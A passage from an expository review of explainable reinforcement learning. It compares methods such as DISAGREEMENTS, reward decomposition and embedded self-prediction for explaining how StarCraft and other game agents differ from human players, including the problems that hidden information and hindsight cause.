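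$$\left|\,[V^L(s_L) + V^D(s_L)] - [V^L(s_D) + V^D(s_D)]\,\right|$$

Amitai and Amir look at the end of the branches because two agents can disagree strongly about a decision that turns out not to matter. For example, if one agent overtakes a car on the left and the other overtakes it on the right, both may be back in the same place a few seconds later.

Here is an example with invented numbers for two StarCraft agents. In each sum, the leader's value comes first.

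| Leader's choice / disagreer's choice | End of leader's branch | End of disagreer's branch | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend / attack | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Four Marine buildings / five | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15 | 0.05 |
| Expand / research | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0.00 |

The first disagreement ranks highest because both agents rate the result of defending as better. The second is trivial and correctly drops out. The third gets an importance of zero even though each agent rates its own result very highly and the other's as terrible, because the two ratings cancel out. The formula is good at finding cases where one agent made a choice that both rate as worse, but it can miss a real difference in how the agents judge the results, which is often what a person asking about an agent's strange move wants to hear about.

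### What viewers learned from the videos

Amitai and Amir tested the videos in two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They compared DISAGREEMENTS with HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that makes a separate video for each agent. HIGHLIGHTS picks the moments when the gap between an agent's best and second-best action values is largest. It may pick the same moments for two good agents, and if both agents do the same thing in those moments, the videos don't show how they differ.

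In the first study, 74 people watched agents play Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river, and had to say which of two agents was better. The best agent averaged about 110,000 points, and the other two about 50,000 and 55,000. People who saw the DISAGREEMENTS videos did significantly better than the HIGHLIGHTS group on all three pairs. Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the strongest agent looked indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

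It's unclear how much of this improvement came from choosing better moments. The DISAGREEMENTS videos show both agents together, while HIGHLIGHTS viewers had to compare two separate videos. Showing the agents together may have helped by itself. A fairer test would also show both agents together in the moments that HIGHLIGHTS selects.

In the second study, 45 people watched both kinds of video of cars on a busy motorway. Amitai and Amir had trained the cars to prioritise different things, such as speed, distance from other cars or staying in the right-hand lane, and participants were asked which car showed more of a given trait. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair of cars, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS video of one car happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. On a question about the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, though the difference wasn't significant. One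 car in that pair kept its distance from others, but the DISAGREEMENTS clips showed it only when there was no car in front of it, so it drove fast and looked careless.

Most participants found the two kinds of video equally helpful, and neither study found a significant difference in confidence or satisfaction. The people who judged the Frogger agents more accurately didn't feel more confident in their answers. Overall, the studies provide decent evidence that these videos help people spot the stronger agent, and weak evidence that they help people describe how two agents differ. Neither study used StarCraft, and every comparison was between two machine players.

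### Preference or ability

Players who ask about a disagreement often want to know whether the agent is better or just prefers a different way of playing. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) try to separate differences in ability from differences in preference in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They collect disagreements in the same way as Amitai and Amir, and count one as a difference in preference if it passes three tests.

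For agents $A$ and $B$ in a disagreement state $s$, the first test is whether they are confident in their choices. Gajcin and colleagues use a function called softmax, which turns a list of action values into shares that add up to 1, with the largest share going to the best action. The average of the two agents' largest shares has to exceed a threshold:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max \mathrm{softmax}(Q_A(s)) + \max \mathrm{softmax}(Q_B(s))\right] > \alpha$$

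The agents must also agree about how good the situation is, and each must end up about equally satisfied with where its own choice led. If $o_A$ and $o_B$ are the last states of the two branches, this means

$$|V_A(s) - V_B(s)| < \beta \quad \text{and} \quad |V_A(o_A) - V_B(o_B)| < \gamma$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.8 and the other two thresholds to 0.1. In the invented example above, the choice between expanding and researching passes the last test because each agent values its own result at 0.9. This method can therefore detect the kind of disagreement that the DISAGREEMENTS formula misses. If agent $B$ had valued its own result at only 0.4, the method would reject the disagreement, since $B$ probably handled a promising situation badly.

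Gajcin and colleagues tried this on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane with another car in it. A cautious agent slowed down and merged behind the other car. They then trained agents with rewards for making progress that increased from level 1 to level 4. The level 1 agent also merged behind, and the method found no differences of preference in its 1,490 disagreements with the cautious agent. The other agents sped up and merged in front. The method found 182 differences of preference in 2,779 disagreements at level 2, 216 in 2,464 at level 3, and 927 in 2,756 at level 4.

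They also compared each agent with a second agent trained for just as long on the same reward, and with one that had trained for a tenth of the time and never learned the task. The method correctly found no differences of preference in either comparison. The agents with equal training still disagreed about 2,000 times or more in most of these runs, even though they had the same goals and similar ability. So a large number of disagreements between an agent and a human baseline would not, by itself, show that they play in meaningfully different ways.

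The results come from one simple driving task, and Gajcin and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand. The confidence test would not work in Tug-of-War without changes, because action values there lie between 0 and 1. Even with two options, one a certain win and the other a certain loss, the largest softmax share is 0.73, so no disagreement could reach the 0.8 threshold.

The explanations are also very basic. One lists five measurements, including position, speed and steering angle, and shows whether the cautious agent prefers larger or smaller values of each than the other agent does. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people found these explanations useful.

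"Preference" also needs a slightly different meaning in StarCraft, because the driving agents had different rewards, while both players in a StarCraft match want to win. A difference of preference would be something like one player choosing early aggression and another choosing slow growth, when each plan gives the player who chose it about the same chance of winning. AlphaStar's preference for Stalkers doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it may have depended on AlphaStar's ability to control them.

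### Replacing one of the agents with a person

Both methods ask each player for a choice at every step. Nobody can answer hundreds of questions during a real-time game, but an imitation model can answer for them. The definition of a disagreement would then have to change. Amitai and Amir make each agent choose its single best action, and doing the same with an imitation model would discard most of what it has learned about people. Even Maia-3's first choice differs from the person's actual move 43% of the time. It would be better to count a disagreement only when the model predicts that fewer than, say, 5% of people would do what the agent did. Building soldiers in the earlier example would not count, because the model predicts that 35% of people would do it.

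The bigger problem is that the methods need action values from both players, and people don't assign numerical values to their actions. Using only the agent's values avoids this problem but assumes that the agent is right. Suppose an agent wrongly predicts that a damaged base will recover. It will assign a high value to the end of its own branch and a low value to the end of the human's, so the disagreement will appear near the top of the list as a serious human mistake. If the agent fails to detect a danger, it may value both branches equally, and the disagreement will disappear from the list. In both cases, the person would not learn that the agent had made a mistake.

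Chess researchers can avoid this problem by using Stockfish to evaluate human moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used it to measure how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning. Stockfish is so much stronger than the players that few would dispute its evaluations. AlphaStar had no such lead over the best StarCraft players, so its evaluations of a good player's choices deserve less trust.

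Perhaps the most promising substitute is to estimate values from how human games turned out. Mathieu and colleagues trained a network to predict the final result from a situation in a replay, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, if people keep playing as they usually do. In another invented example, if players won 120 of 200 similar games and lost the rest, the value would be 0.2. Blizzard's matchmaking helps because it usually pairs players of similar skill, so the result depends less on one player being much better. Mathieu and colleagues used these values to improve their agents rather than to explain them, but the values would fit the DISAGREEMENTS formula, which only needs values for the last states.

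Values for individual *actions* would be much harder to learn from replays, because almost none of the possible actions appear in the data. In experiments by Mathieu and colleagues, methods that relied on learning action values did badly, and some of the methods they tried couldn't win a single game against the weakest opponent.

If replay values were available, it would be better to keep them separate from the agent's values than to add the two together. Suppose the agent attacks early and estimates that the attack gives it an excellent chance of winning. If the replay values are also high, people tend to win from that position too, and the attack may be worth copying. If the replay values are low, either the agent is overestimating its chances or it can win from a position where most people can't. The player couldn't tell which was true from the values alone, but could use the disagreement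 to choose which positions to examine.

Replay values are least reliable for situations that people rarely reach, and an agent that plays strangely will produce many of those. They can also reflect the circumstances in which people make a choice rather than the quality of the choice itself. Players may expand mainly when they have scouted and know they are safe, so the replays would overstate the value of expanding for someone who hadn't scouted. It is also easy to build a predictor that only detects who is already ahead. Białecki and colleagues predicted winners well from economic data alone, but some of their models used averages over the whole match, including resources destroyed in the final battles, whereas a value for a decision at minute five can only use what had happened by then.

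A more direct option is to show people how both branches ended and ask who they think is winning. This would be slow, but it would only be needed for a short list of disagreements, and it would capture the opinion of the person who asked for the explanation.

The methods also need to rewind the game and play it out differently. Amitai and Amir ran each branch for only five steps in Frogger and ten in the motorway simulation. By Mathieu and colleagues' figures, a StarCraft player acts about twice a second, so ten actions cover roughly five seconds, which might be enough to judge a small fight. Ontañón and colleagues expect a strategic decision to play out over about three minutes, so each branch would need around 340 actions to show its results. Over that many actions, an imitation model's small errors could add up until it no longer played like a person. It might also start one player's plan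 and continue with another's. The opponent would respond differently in each branch, so a researcher would have to model it too and run each branch several times.

The comparison would be easy in Tug-of-War, where a player makes only six decisions in three minutes, but someone would first have to recruit many people to play it.

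## What does hidden information do to the comparison?

Both players can see nearly everything that matters in chess and Tug-of-War, but not in the full game of StarCraft. An agent and a human may therefore choose differently because they have different information, even when their screens show the same thing.

A game is partially observable if each player receives an observation of the game state rather than the state itself, as under StarCraft's fog of war.

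In chess, the current position is almost all a player needs to choose a move. In a partially observable game, earlier observations can contain information about things that are now out of sight, so a good policy depends on the whole history. If $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action, the policy gives the probability

$$\pi(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_t)$$

AlphaStar's policy chooses each action based on the history of its observations and actions, and Vinyals and colleagues gave its network a memory that carries information from one step to the next. A belief reduces this history to what the player needs from it, a set of probabilities for the things the player cannot see.

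Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, tested how much a player's past observations reveal in the original StarCraft. They used about 65,000 human replays to rebuild both what one player saw and what was on the map. Their networks received the player's view over time and predicted the enemy's units and buildings up to 30 seconds ahead. The networks predicted the types of enemy building barely better than a simple rule of remembering everything seen so far and adding whatever must have been built first. They improved much more on simple rules at locating enemy units, including units hidden by the fog.

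Without the history, a model has less information to predict from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II*, trained a language model to predict a player's view five seconds ahead from the current view and the player's planned orders. They measured the distance between the predicted and real positions of units, with a penalty for missing or invented ones. For the player's own side, the model's error was 3.46, compared with 8.37 for copying the current view. For the enemy's side, its error was 18.09, slightly worse than the 16.13 for copying.

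### Same screen, different decision

Suppose a StarCraft player has to decide whether to build defences against an air attack. From experience, she puts the chance of an attack at 0.3. The defences cost 100 minerals and work perfectly, and an attack without them would do 500 minerals' worth of damage. Without them she would lose 0.3 × 500 = 150 minerals' worth on average, which is more than the defences cost, so she should build them.

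Another player has the same experience, but he sent a scout into the enemy base a minute ago and it found no sign of aircraft. The scout may have missed something. Say that a scout finds nothing 40% of the time when an air attack is coming, and 80% of the time when one isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

$$P(\text{air} \mid \text{nothing seen}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.68} \approx 0.18$$

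He now loses about 88 on average by skipping the defences, which is less than 100, so he should skip them. If the scout has since died, the two players' screens may be identical. The players disagree only because of what he saw a minute ago, and he can explain the difference by telling her about it.

Players with the same belief can still disagree because they value the outcomes differently. Suppose both have scouted and put the chance of an attack at 0.18, but she expects an undefended attack to do 800 damage. She would then lose 141 on average by skipping the defense, so she builds it. Telling her what the scout saw won't help, since she already knows. He has to explain why he expects less damage, perhaps because he can pull his workers out of danger faster than she can.

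They may also differ in planning. Suppose neither has scouted and they agree on all the original numbers. She compares building with skipping, and builds for 100 minerals. He considers sending a scout first, for 5 minerals, and building only if it finds something. In 12% of games an attack is coming and the scout misses it, which adds 60 to his average cost per game. In 32% of games the scout finds something and he builds, which adds 32. His plan costs 97 on average, slightly less than hers, provided there is still time to build when the scout gets back. To explain why he didn't build straight away, he has to mention the decision he planned to make later.

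An action value doesn't show which of these differences is responsible. A value of −88 for skipping could mean an 18% chance of losing 500 or a 44% chance of losing 200.

Researchers could test for a difference in information by giving both players the same history, for example by feeding a policy like AlphaStar's everything a human had seen and done up to the decision. If the policy then chose what the human chose, the original disagreement probably came from information. An imitation model needs the same treatment, and so does the second agent in DISAGREEMENTS, which otherwise has to judge the leader's situation without knowing what the leader saw earlier. The test is less reliable if the agent always scouts, because it will have had little practice deciding without a scout's report. The test can also hide an important difference, since the agent's own earlier decisions might never have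 led to that situation.

### Expectations about the opponent

The 0.3 in the example came from experience, which differs between agents and people. Someone who plays on the public server learns how often people attack by air. AlphaStar's reinforcement learning used games against other agents. If air attacks were rarer in its league than among people, AlphaStar might skip defences that a human would build, even if both had seen the same things.

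This dependence is easier to study in Ataraxos, an agent for the board game Stratego, because it has a separate network for its beliefs. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em poker. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

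The belief network learned to predict hidden pieces from games that Ataraxos played against itself, where the right answers were available. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate many possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, tests its possible moves against each one, and averages the results. In effect, this method assumes that a human opponent arranges and moves pieces as another copy of Ataraxos would. Sokota and colleagues designed the network's training to help with opponents who play very differently, such as people.

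Ataraxos's rating fell from 2218 to 2148 when its learned belief was replaced with a crude one that assumes the opponent has been moving at random. That was still above the 2095 it reached without looking ahead at all. The margins of error for 2218 and 2148 overlap slightly, so the effect of the crude belief is uncertain. But it seems an agent can play well with quite inaccurate beliefs, so strong play is not a good reason to trust its expectations about the opponent.

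### When the best play is random

The example so far treats the chance of an air attack as fixed, but a good opponent would adjust to how the player defends. The opponent should always attack by air if the player never builds air defences, and never do so if the player always builds them. Suppose preparing an air attack costs the opponent 100 minerals. The table shows how far the player falls behind in each case, with the opponent's spending counted as the player's gain.

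| | Opponent attacks by air | Opponent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds defences | 0 | 100 |
| Player skips them | 400 | 0 |

If a player always makes the same choice, the opponent can take advantage of it. The solution is a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the opponent attacks by air 20% of the time, the player falls behind by 80 on average whether she builds or skips. If she builds 80% of the time, the opponent does equally well with or without an air attack. When both players use these probabilities, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

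Suppose an agent plays this mixed strategy and skips the defences in one game. Any reason for skipping in that game would have supported building just as well. The agent can explain why it builds 80% of the time and that this game was one of the other 20%, but any explanation of why skipping was right in this particular game would be a rationalization.

Mixed strategies also make disagreements harder to interpret. Two players who each build the defences 80% of the time will make different choices in 32% of games, although their policies are identical. Researchers do better to compare the probabilities, which they can read directly from most policies of this kind. Human probabilities are harder to interpret, because an average of 80% could mean that each player builds the defences 80% of the time, or that most players always build them and the rest never do. An opponent who repeatedly meets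 a player who never builds them could exploit that habit, so a player asking for an explanation may need to hear about her own habits rather than the average.

According to Sokota and colleagues, strong Stratego players have to randomize so much that they lose to merely competent players more often than strong chess players do. Ataraxos picks each move at random, using probabilities that its look-ahead search has adjusted towards moves with higher estimated values. A penalty normally stops the search from moving these probabilities too far from what the move network suggests. When Sokota and colleagues removed that penalty, Ataraxos's rating dropped from 2218 to 1733, far below the version with no search. They think the search had started to exploit quirks of the move network that other opponents didn't share. So "this move had the highest estimated value" would be a poor description of how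 the strong version plays.

Players had the impression that Ataraxos uses some common bluffs less than people do, but tries others that people consider much too risky. They also thought it more often puts its Flag, the piece whose capture loses the game, in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and that its movements reveal less about which pieces are which. Sokota and colleagues give no counts to support these impressions.

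Bluffs are difficult to explain because they depend on pieces that the agent doesn't have. Advancing a weak piece boldly can work if the agent would also advance a strong piece that way, because the opponent then can't tell which it is. An explanation that covered only the weak piece would make the move look like a blunder, so the explanation also has to include what the agent would have done with a strong one.

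Poker players already have terms for reasoning about hidden information. Equity is roughly a player's chance of winning the hand, and the opponent's range is the set of hands the opponent might hold. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* that language models often used these ideas badly. GPT-4o called a king and a ten a weak hand and preferred to fold, although it had about 60% equity. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, argued for folding a three and a ten but then raised. The models they tested are no longer current.

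Dai and colleagues then built ToolPoker, which gets its actions, equities and ranges from a solver, a program that approximates equilibrium play. This makes the numbers in its explanations much more reliable. But those numbers may not be why the solver chose an action, so an explanation can be good poker analysis without being faithful.

### Judging with hindsight

People often study StarCraft decisions in replays, which can show both players' units at once. Suppose the player who scouted estimates the chance of an air attack at 0.18 and skips the air defences, and the attack comes. The decision looks careless to someone watching the replay, who has seen the enemy prepare aircraft for two minutes. If the player's estimate was right, an attack will follow about one in six such decisions, but he will still lose less on average by skipping the defences than by building them.

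A game's result is weak evidence about the individual decisions in it, even when the agent is clearly stronger. Generals.io is simpler than StarCraft but is also a real-time strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The agent still lost more than a quarter of those games.

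Hindsight can also make an explanation false. Suppose the explanation is that the agent brought its army home because enemy aircraft were gathering in the north, but the agent had never seen them. That can't be the reason, however well it fits the replay. The agent might have *expected* aircraft because it had seen a building that produces them, but then the explanation should include the building. A program could check for this by rebuilding the player's view from the replay, as Synnaeve and colleagues did, and looking for each fact used in the explanation. It would catch reasons that the agent couldn't have had, but it would miss a false reason based on facts that were in the agent's view.

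Rewinding the game and trying another action can lead to the same mistake that a replay viewer makes. When DISAGREEMENTS rewinds, the hidden units go back to where they really were. In a game where the air attack was coming, the branch with defences will end better, so skipping them will look like a serious error. Ataraxos's approach suggests a fairer comparison, which is to generate many hidden situations that fit what the player had seen, try both actions in each, and average the results. In the example, this would correctly favour skipping the defences, with an average loss of 88 rather than 100. For StarCraft, it would require a model that generates complete, plausible enemy positions, but Synnaeve and colleagues' networks predict only how many units of each type are in each square of a coarse grid.

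AlphaStar's training also used hindsight, because its estimate of how well a situation would turn out drew on the opponent's view as well as its own. The policy that chose the actions never received the opponent's view. In a comparison by Vinyals and colleagues, agents trained with this extra information won 82% of their games on average, and agents trained without it won 22%.

AlphaStar's value estimate is a risky source of explanations because it uses information the policy can't see. If the opponent starts building aircraft out of sight, the estimate may fall while the policy doesn't change. An explanation based on the fall would cite a reason that couldn't have influenced AlphaStar's decision. Hidden aircraft in past training games did affect the policy indirectly, because AlphaStar learned what tends to happen after similar observations. So AlphaStar could have built defences because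 air attacks often follow a certain opening, but not because aircraft were on the way in this game.

Values that assume full information can still be useful during play. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro as the first superhuman agent for Fog of War chess. Obscuro combines a search designed for hidden information with the evaluation function from Stockfish, which was made for ordinary chess. An explanation could include Stockfish's score for a possible position, as long as it made clear that the actual position might be different.

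A human baseline can also use information the player didn't have yet. During training, AlphaStar's imitation network usually received a summary of the human player's strategy that included units from later in the game. If a player built anti-air units in minute eight because of something she scouted in minute seven, the summary could reveal those units to the network in minute five. Vinyals and colleagues left the summary blank 10% of the time, so the network can make predictions without it. Anyone using such a network as a human baseline should leave the summary blank.

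### Reading expectations from inside the agent

If an explanation refers to what an agent expected, researchers need a way to measure that expectation. They can read it directly from Ataraxos's belief network, but AlphaStar has no separate belief network. Any expectations it has are somewhere in the numbers it carries in memory. Researchers could look for them with probes, like the ones that read chess concepts from Maia-2's internal activity.

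OpenAI Five was an agent that played Dota 2, a game with hidden information between two teams of five. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), researchers at OpenAI, trained small networks to predict future events from the agent's memory. The target was 1 just before an event, such as the destruction of a tower, and was multiplied by $1 - \frac{1}{900}$ for each step further back in time. At about 7.5 steps a second, the target one minute before an event was about 0.61.

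In 1,000 games that OpenAI Five played against itself, the probes often predicted which buildings each team would attack, and Raiman and colleagues found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a match against the world champions, OG, a probe predicted an attack on a particular tower, and the team approached it 27 seconds later. When an enemy came to defend, the probe stopped predicting that the attack would continue. Raiman and colleagues attribute some of the wrong predictions to partial information and to how unpredictable the enemy players were.

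According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), most of these probes were trained without changing the agent, but the one that predicted the chance of winning had a very small influence on the agent's training. Keeping probes separate from the agent's training matters because a probe that can change the agent may add information to the agent's memory.

These results show that OpenAI Five's memory contained information about what would happen next, but it's less clear that it contained a plan. An experienced spectator can often predict an attack from where everyone is standing, and a probe might do the same if the memory contains those positions. The predictions of enemy attacks kept improving throughout the agent's training, so the agent had probably learned something that helped predict them. A more direct check would be to train another predictor on the observations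 alone and see whether it does as well.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) ran this check on three language models in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. The models played a simple repeated game, a version of poker and a word game in which one player has a secret identity. In four of five tests, probes identified the hidden information more accurately than the models did when asked in words. Predictors trained directly on the visible record came close to the probes only at estimating how often an opponent chose each action. They did little better than chance at working out the opponent's type. So the models had turned the record into a more useful internal representation, but often didn't report that information in their answers.

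Probes can still find information that a player's decisions don't depend on. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on over two million computer-generated poker hands. Probes of the model identified the type of hand, such as a pair, about 98% of the time. The probes' estimates of the hand's chance of winning had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulations. This shows that the model contained some information about the chance of winning, but not whether it used that information to predict what players would do.

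To test whether beliefs affected decisions, Sobotka and colleagues changed the models' internal activity in the direction that their probes associated with a different belief. For example, they shifted a model's activity towards the belief that its opponent had a higher card, then checked whether its choices became more like those it made when the opponent really had one. In the repeated game, a similar change worked in about 70% of trials. For one model playing poker, it worked about half the time, which is no better than chance. The models may have barely used the belief, or the probes may have identified the wrong direction.

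Another result doesn't depend on intervening at the right place in the model. In the repeated game, a player who chose the best reply to the belief found by the probe would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games. The model therefore contained useful information that it used poorly. An explanation that cites that belief as the reason for one of the model's choices could be wrong even if the belief is real.

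Researchers could run similar tests on a StarCraft agent. They would train a probe to read the agent's estimate of the chance of an air attack, and record it before and after a scout finds nothing. In the example above, finding nothing is half as likely when an attack is coming as when it isn't, so the odds of an attack should halve from 3:7 to 1.5:7, a probability of about 0.18. Sobotka and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the language models' beliefs changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires in early rounds, but less so as the games went on. The researchers could then raise the agent's estimate from 0.18 back to 0.3. If the agent now built the defences, that would be good evidence that it had skipped them because it considered an attack unlikely.

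## How can an agent be built so that its values give its reasons?

Probing an agent for its expectations after training can reveal information that the agent doesn't use. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes the same problem in agents built on language models. A simple readout of a model's internal activity contained information about which action was better, but that information didn't determine what the model did.

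An alternative is to design the agent so that its values can only come from quantities people understand. The Oregon State group did this at first by splitting the reward into parts, and later by making the agent predict other events in the game.

### Splitting the reward

A game's reward is often a sum of several kinds of reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gives the example of a strategy game with points for damaging enemies and penalties for damage to allies. An ordinary agent receives only the total. In reward decomposition, the idea that Erwig and colleagues had proposed, the agent receives each kind separately and learns a separate action value for each. If $c$ stands for a kind of reward, the ordinary action value is the sum of the parts:

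$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose an agent values attacking at 9 (12 for damaging enemies and −3 for losses) and waiting at 5 (6 and −1). Subtracting the values for waiting from those for attacking gives +6 for damage and −2 for losses. The agent prefers to attack because it expects to do more damage, even though it also expects to lose more. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues call such a list of differences a reward difference explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. Pocius and colleagues published one from StarCraft II, for the task in which five soldiers pick an enemy group to attack. The agent chose the bottom-left group over the top-left one because it expected more reward for damaging Marines.

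These explanations can go badly wrong if the agent learns each part on its own. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture, did this to speed up learning, and Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with gold worth 10 and a treasure worth 15. When the agent stood directly below the treasure, it repeatedly walked sideways into a wall until time ran out. Its gold value was calculated as if it would go for the gold next, and its treasure value as if it would go for the treasure next, so walking into the wall appeared to lead to both. Stepping up appeared to lead only to the treasure, because reaching the treasure ends the game.

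Juozapaitis and colleagues fixed this by basing every part on the same future actions. Their method first finds the action with the highest *total* value in the next situation, then updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take that action. They proved that each part converges to its correct value if the agent stores its values in a table, keeps trying every action in every situation, and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate. In the grid world, which was small enough to calculate the correct values exactly, a neural-network version of the method ended up with almost no error, while the older method's values stayed far off.

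Separate values can also expose problems that a total would hide. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the designers had added small rewards for slowing down and approaching the landing pad, to make learning easier. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that these rewards drove nearly all of the agent's decisions, and that the penalty for crashing hardly mattered, even near the ground.

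*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends reward decomposition to actor-critic agents, in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going. AlphaStar has this general design. In such an agent, the separate values would show what training had encouraged, but a different part would still choose the actions. *TalkToAgent* (2025) automates the decomposition by having a language model rewrite the code for a reward function so that it returns each component separately, with a name for each.

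But a reward can be split only if it has more than one part, and Tug-of-War gives just a 1 for a win and a 0 for a loss. Designers could add rewards for damaging bases, but the agent might then put damage ahead of winning, much as the lander followed its hints. Lin and colleagues kept the simple reward and looked for the reasons elsewhere.

### Predicting other events

A generalized value function works like an action value, but it adds up something other than reward. Designers choose a list of features $F$, which are measurable things that happen in the game. For a policy $\pi$, the function gives the expected total of each feature from now on:

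$$Q_F^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(s_0,a_0) + \gamma F(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 F(s_2,a_2) + \ldots\right]$$

The game starts in state $s$ with action $a$, and the player follows $\pi$ afterwards. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.9999 in Tug-of-War, so it makes almost no difference. One feature is the share of the top base's health that enemy Immortals destroy in each wave. If the agent expects them to destroy 10% in each of the next three waves and nothing after that, that feature's expected total is about 0.3. Another feature is 1 if the game ends with the agent's top base as the weakest of the four, and 0 at all other times. It can only be 1 once, so its expected total is about the probability that the game ends this way.

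Lin and colleagues built one Tug-of-War agent with 17 features. Twelve measure the damage to each of the four bases by each of the three unit types, four record which base is weakest at the end, and one records whether the game lasts all 40 waves. A second agent has 131 features, which also cover income, the number of units produced, where units survive, and how much damage each unit type does to each other type.

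Researchers could train predictions like these alongside any agent, but the agent might be choosing for other reasons. The embedded self-prediction model, or ESP, prevents this by calculating the action value from the predictions:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{C}\big(\hat{Q}_F(s,a)\big)$$

One neural network predicts the features for each action. A second network, the combining function $\hat{C}$, turns those predictions into an estimate of the agent's chance of winning. The combining function receives nothing else, so two actions with the same predictions must get the same value.

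Reward decomposition is a special case in which the features are kinds of reward and the combining function adds them. Tug-of-War needs a more flexible function, because a player who loses either base loses the game. Losing 80% of one base's health and none of the other's is more dangerous than losing 40% of each, although the total is the same.

### Training the two networks

After each decision, the agent stores the situation, its action, the reward, the features that occurred and the next situation. It then looks up the action $a'$ that has the highest value in the next situation $s'$, and uses it to set a target for each network:

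$$\text{predictions: } F + \gamma\,\hat{Q}'_F(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{combining function: } r + \beta\,\hat{Q}'(s',a')$$

Suppose the agent predicts that Immortals will destroy 60% of its top base. They destroy 10% in the next wave, and the agent then expects them to destroy another 30%. The target is the sum, 40%, so training lowers the original prediction towards it. The second target is the one ordinarily used to update action values.

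When the combining function gets a value wrong, training adjusts only that function, not the prediction network. If these errors also changed the prediction network, the number labelled "damage to the top base" could become whatever number best helped estimate the chance of winning and no longer match its label.

The predictions and the policy in this design depend on each other, because the predictions describe what will happen if the agent follows its policy, and the policy chooses the action with the highest value, which is calculated from the predictions. If the agent gets better at defending the top lane, its old predictions of damage there become too high. Correcting them may change which action has the highest value, which makes other predictions out of date. Lin and colleagues limit this problem by calculating the targets from frozen copies of both networks, marked by primes in the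 formulas. In Tug-of-War, they replace the copies every 6,000 training steps.

They also prove that in a simplified version, which uses tables in place of neural networks, the policy converges to the best possible one and the predictions come as close as desired to the correct ones for that policy. The proof requires that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that the frozen copies stay in place for long enough. Tiny changes in the predictions must also not move them to a different table entry, and the features must carry enough information that, roughly, any two actions with the same predictions have the same correct value.

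That last condition can easily fail. Suppose one purchase would always cost a base half its health, and another would leave an even chance of losing the base or keeping it undamaged. The expected damage is the same, but the second purchase loses the game half the time. An agent that predicted only damage couldn't tell them apart. The features for how the game ends help because they would show the higher risk of losing the base. Lin and colleagues have no such proof for the neural networks they used, though there isn't one for ordinary deep Q-learning either.

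### From predictions to reasons

An explanation must show how much each predicted difference mattered, as well as list the differences. If the combining function were a weighted sum, multiplying each difference by its weight would show this. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues adapted a method called integrated gradients.

Let $x$ be the list of predictions for the agent's action and $y$ the list for the foil. Imagine changing $y$ into $x$ gradually, with every prediction moving in a straight line, so that after a fraction $t$ of the way the list is $y + t(x-y)$. During each small step, the value changes by the size of the step times the sum, over all predictions, of the difference $x_i - y_i$ times the slope of the combining function for that prediction. Adding up all the steps gives

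$$\hat{C}(x) - \hat{C}(y) = \sum_i \theta_i\,(x_i - y_i), \qquad \theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat{C}}{\partial x_i}\big(y + t(x-y)\big)\,dt$$

The weight $\theta_i$ is the average slope along the path. The left side is the agent's preference for its own action, and each product on the right is one feature's contribution to that preference. Lin and colleagues approximate this average by measuring the slope at 30 points.

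In the earlier example, an agent buys Marines for the top lane when an experienced player would save for a pylon. To use invented numbers, the agent might have three features and value its own choice at 0.55 and the player's at 0.30.

| Prediction | Buy Marines | Save for a pylon | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the agent's top base | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 | −1.0 | +0.60 |
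| Future income | 400 | 800 | −400 | 0.001 | −0.40 |
| Damage to the enemy's top base | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.5 | +0.05 |

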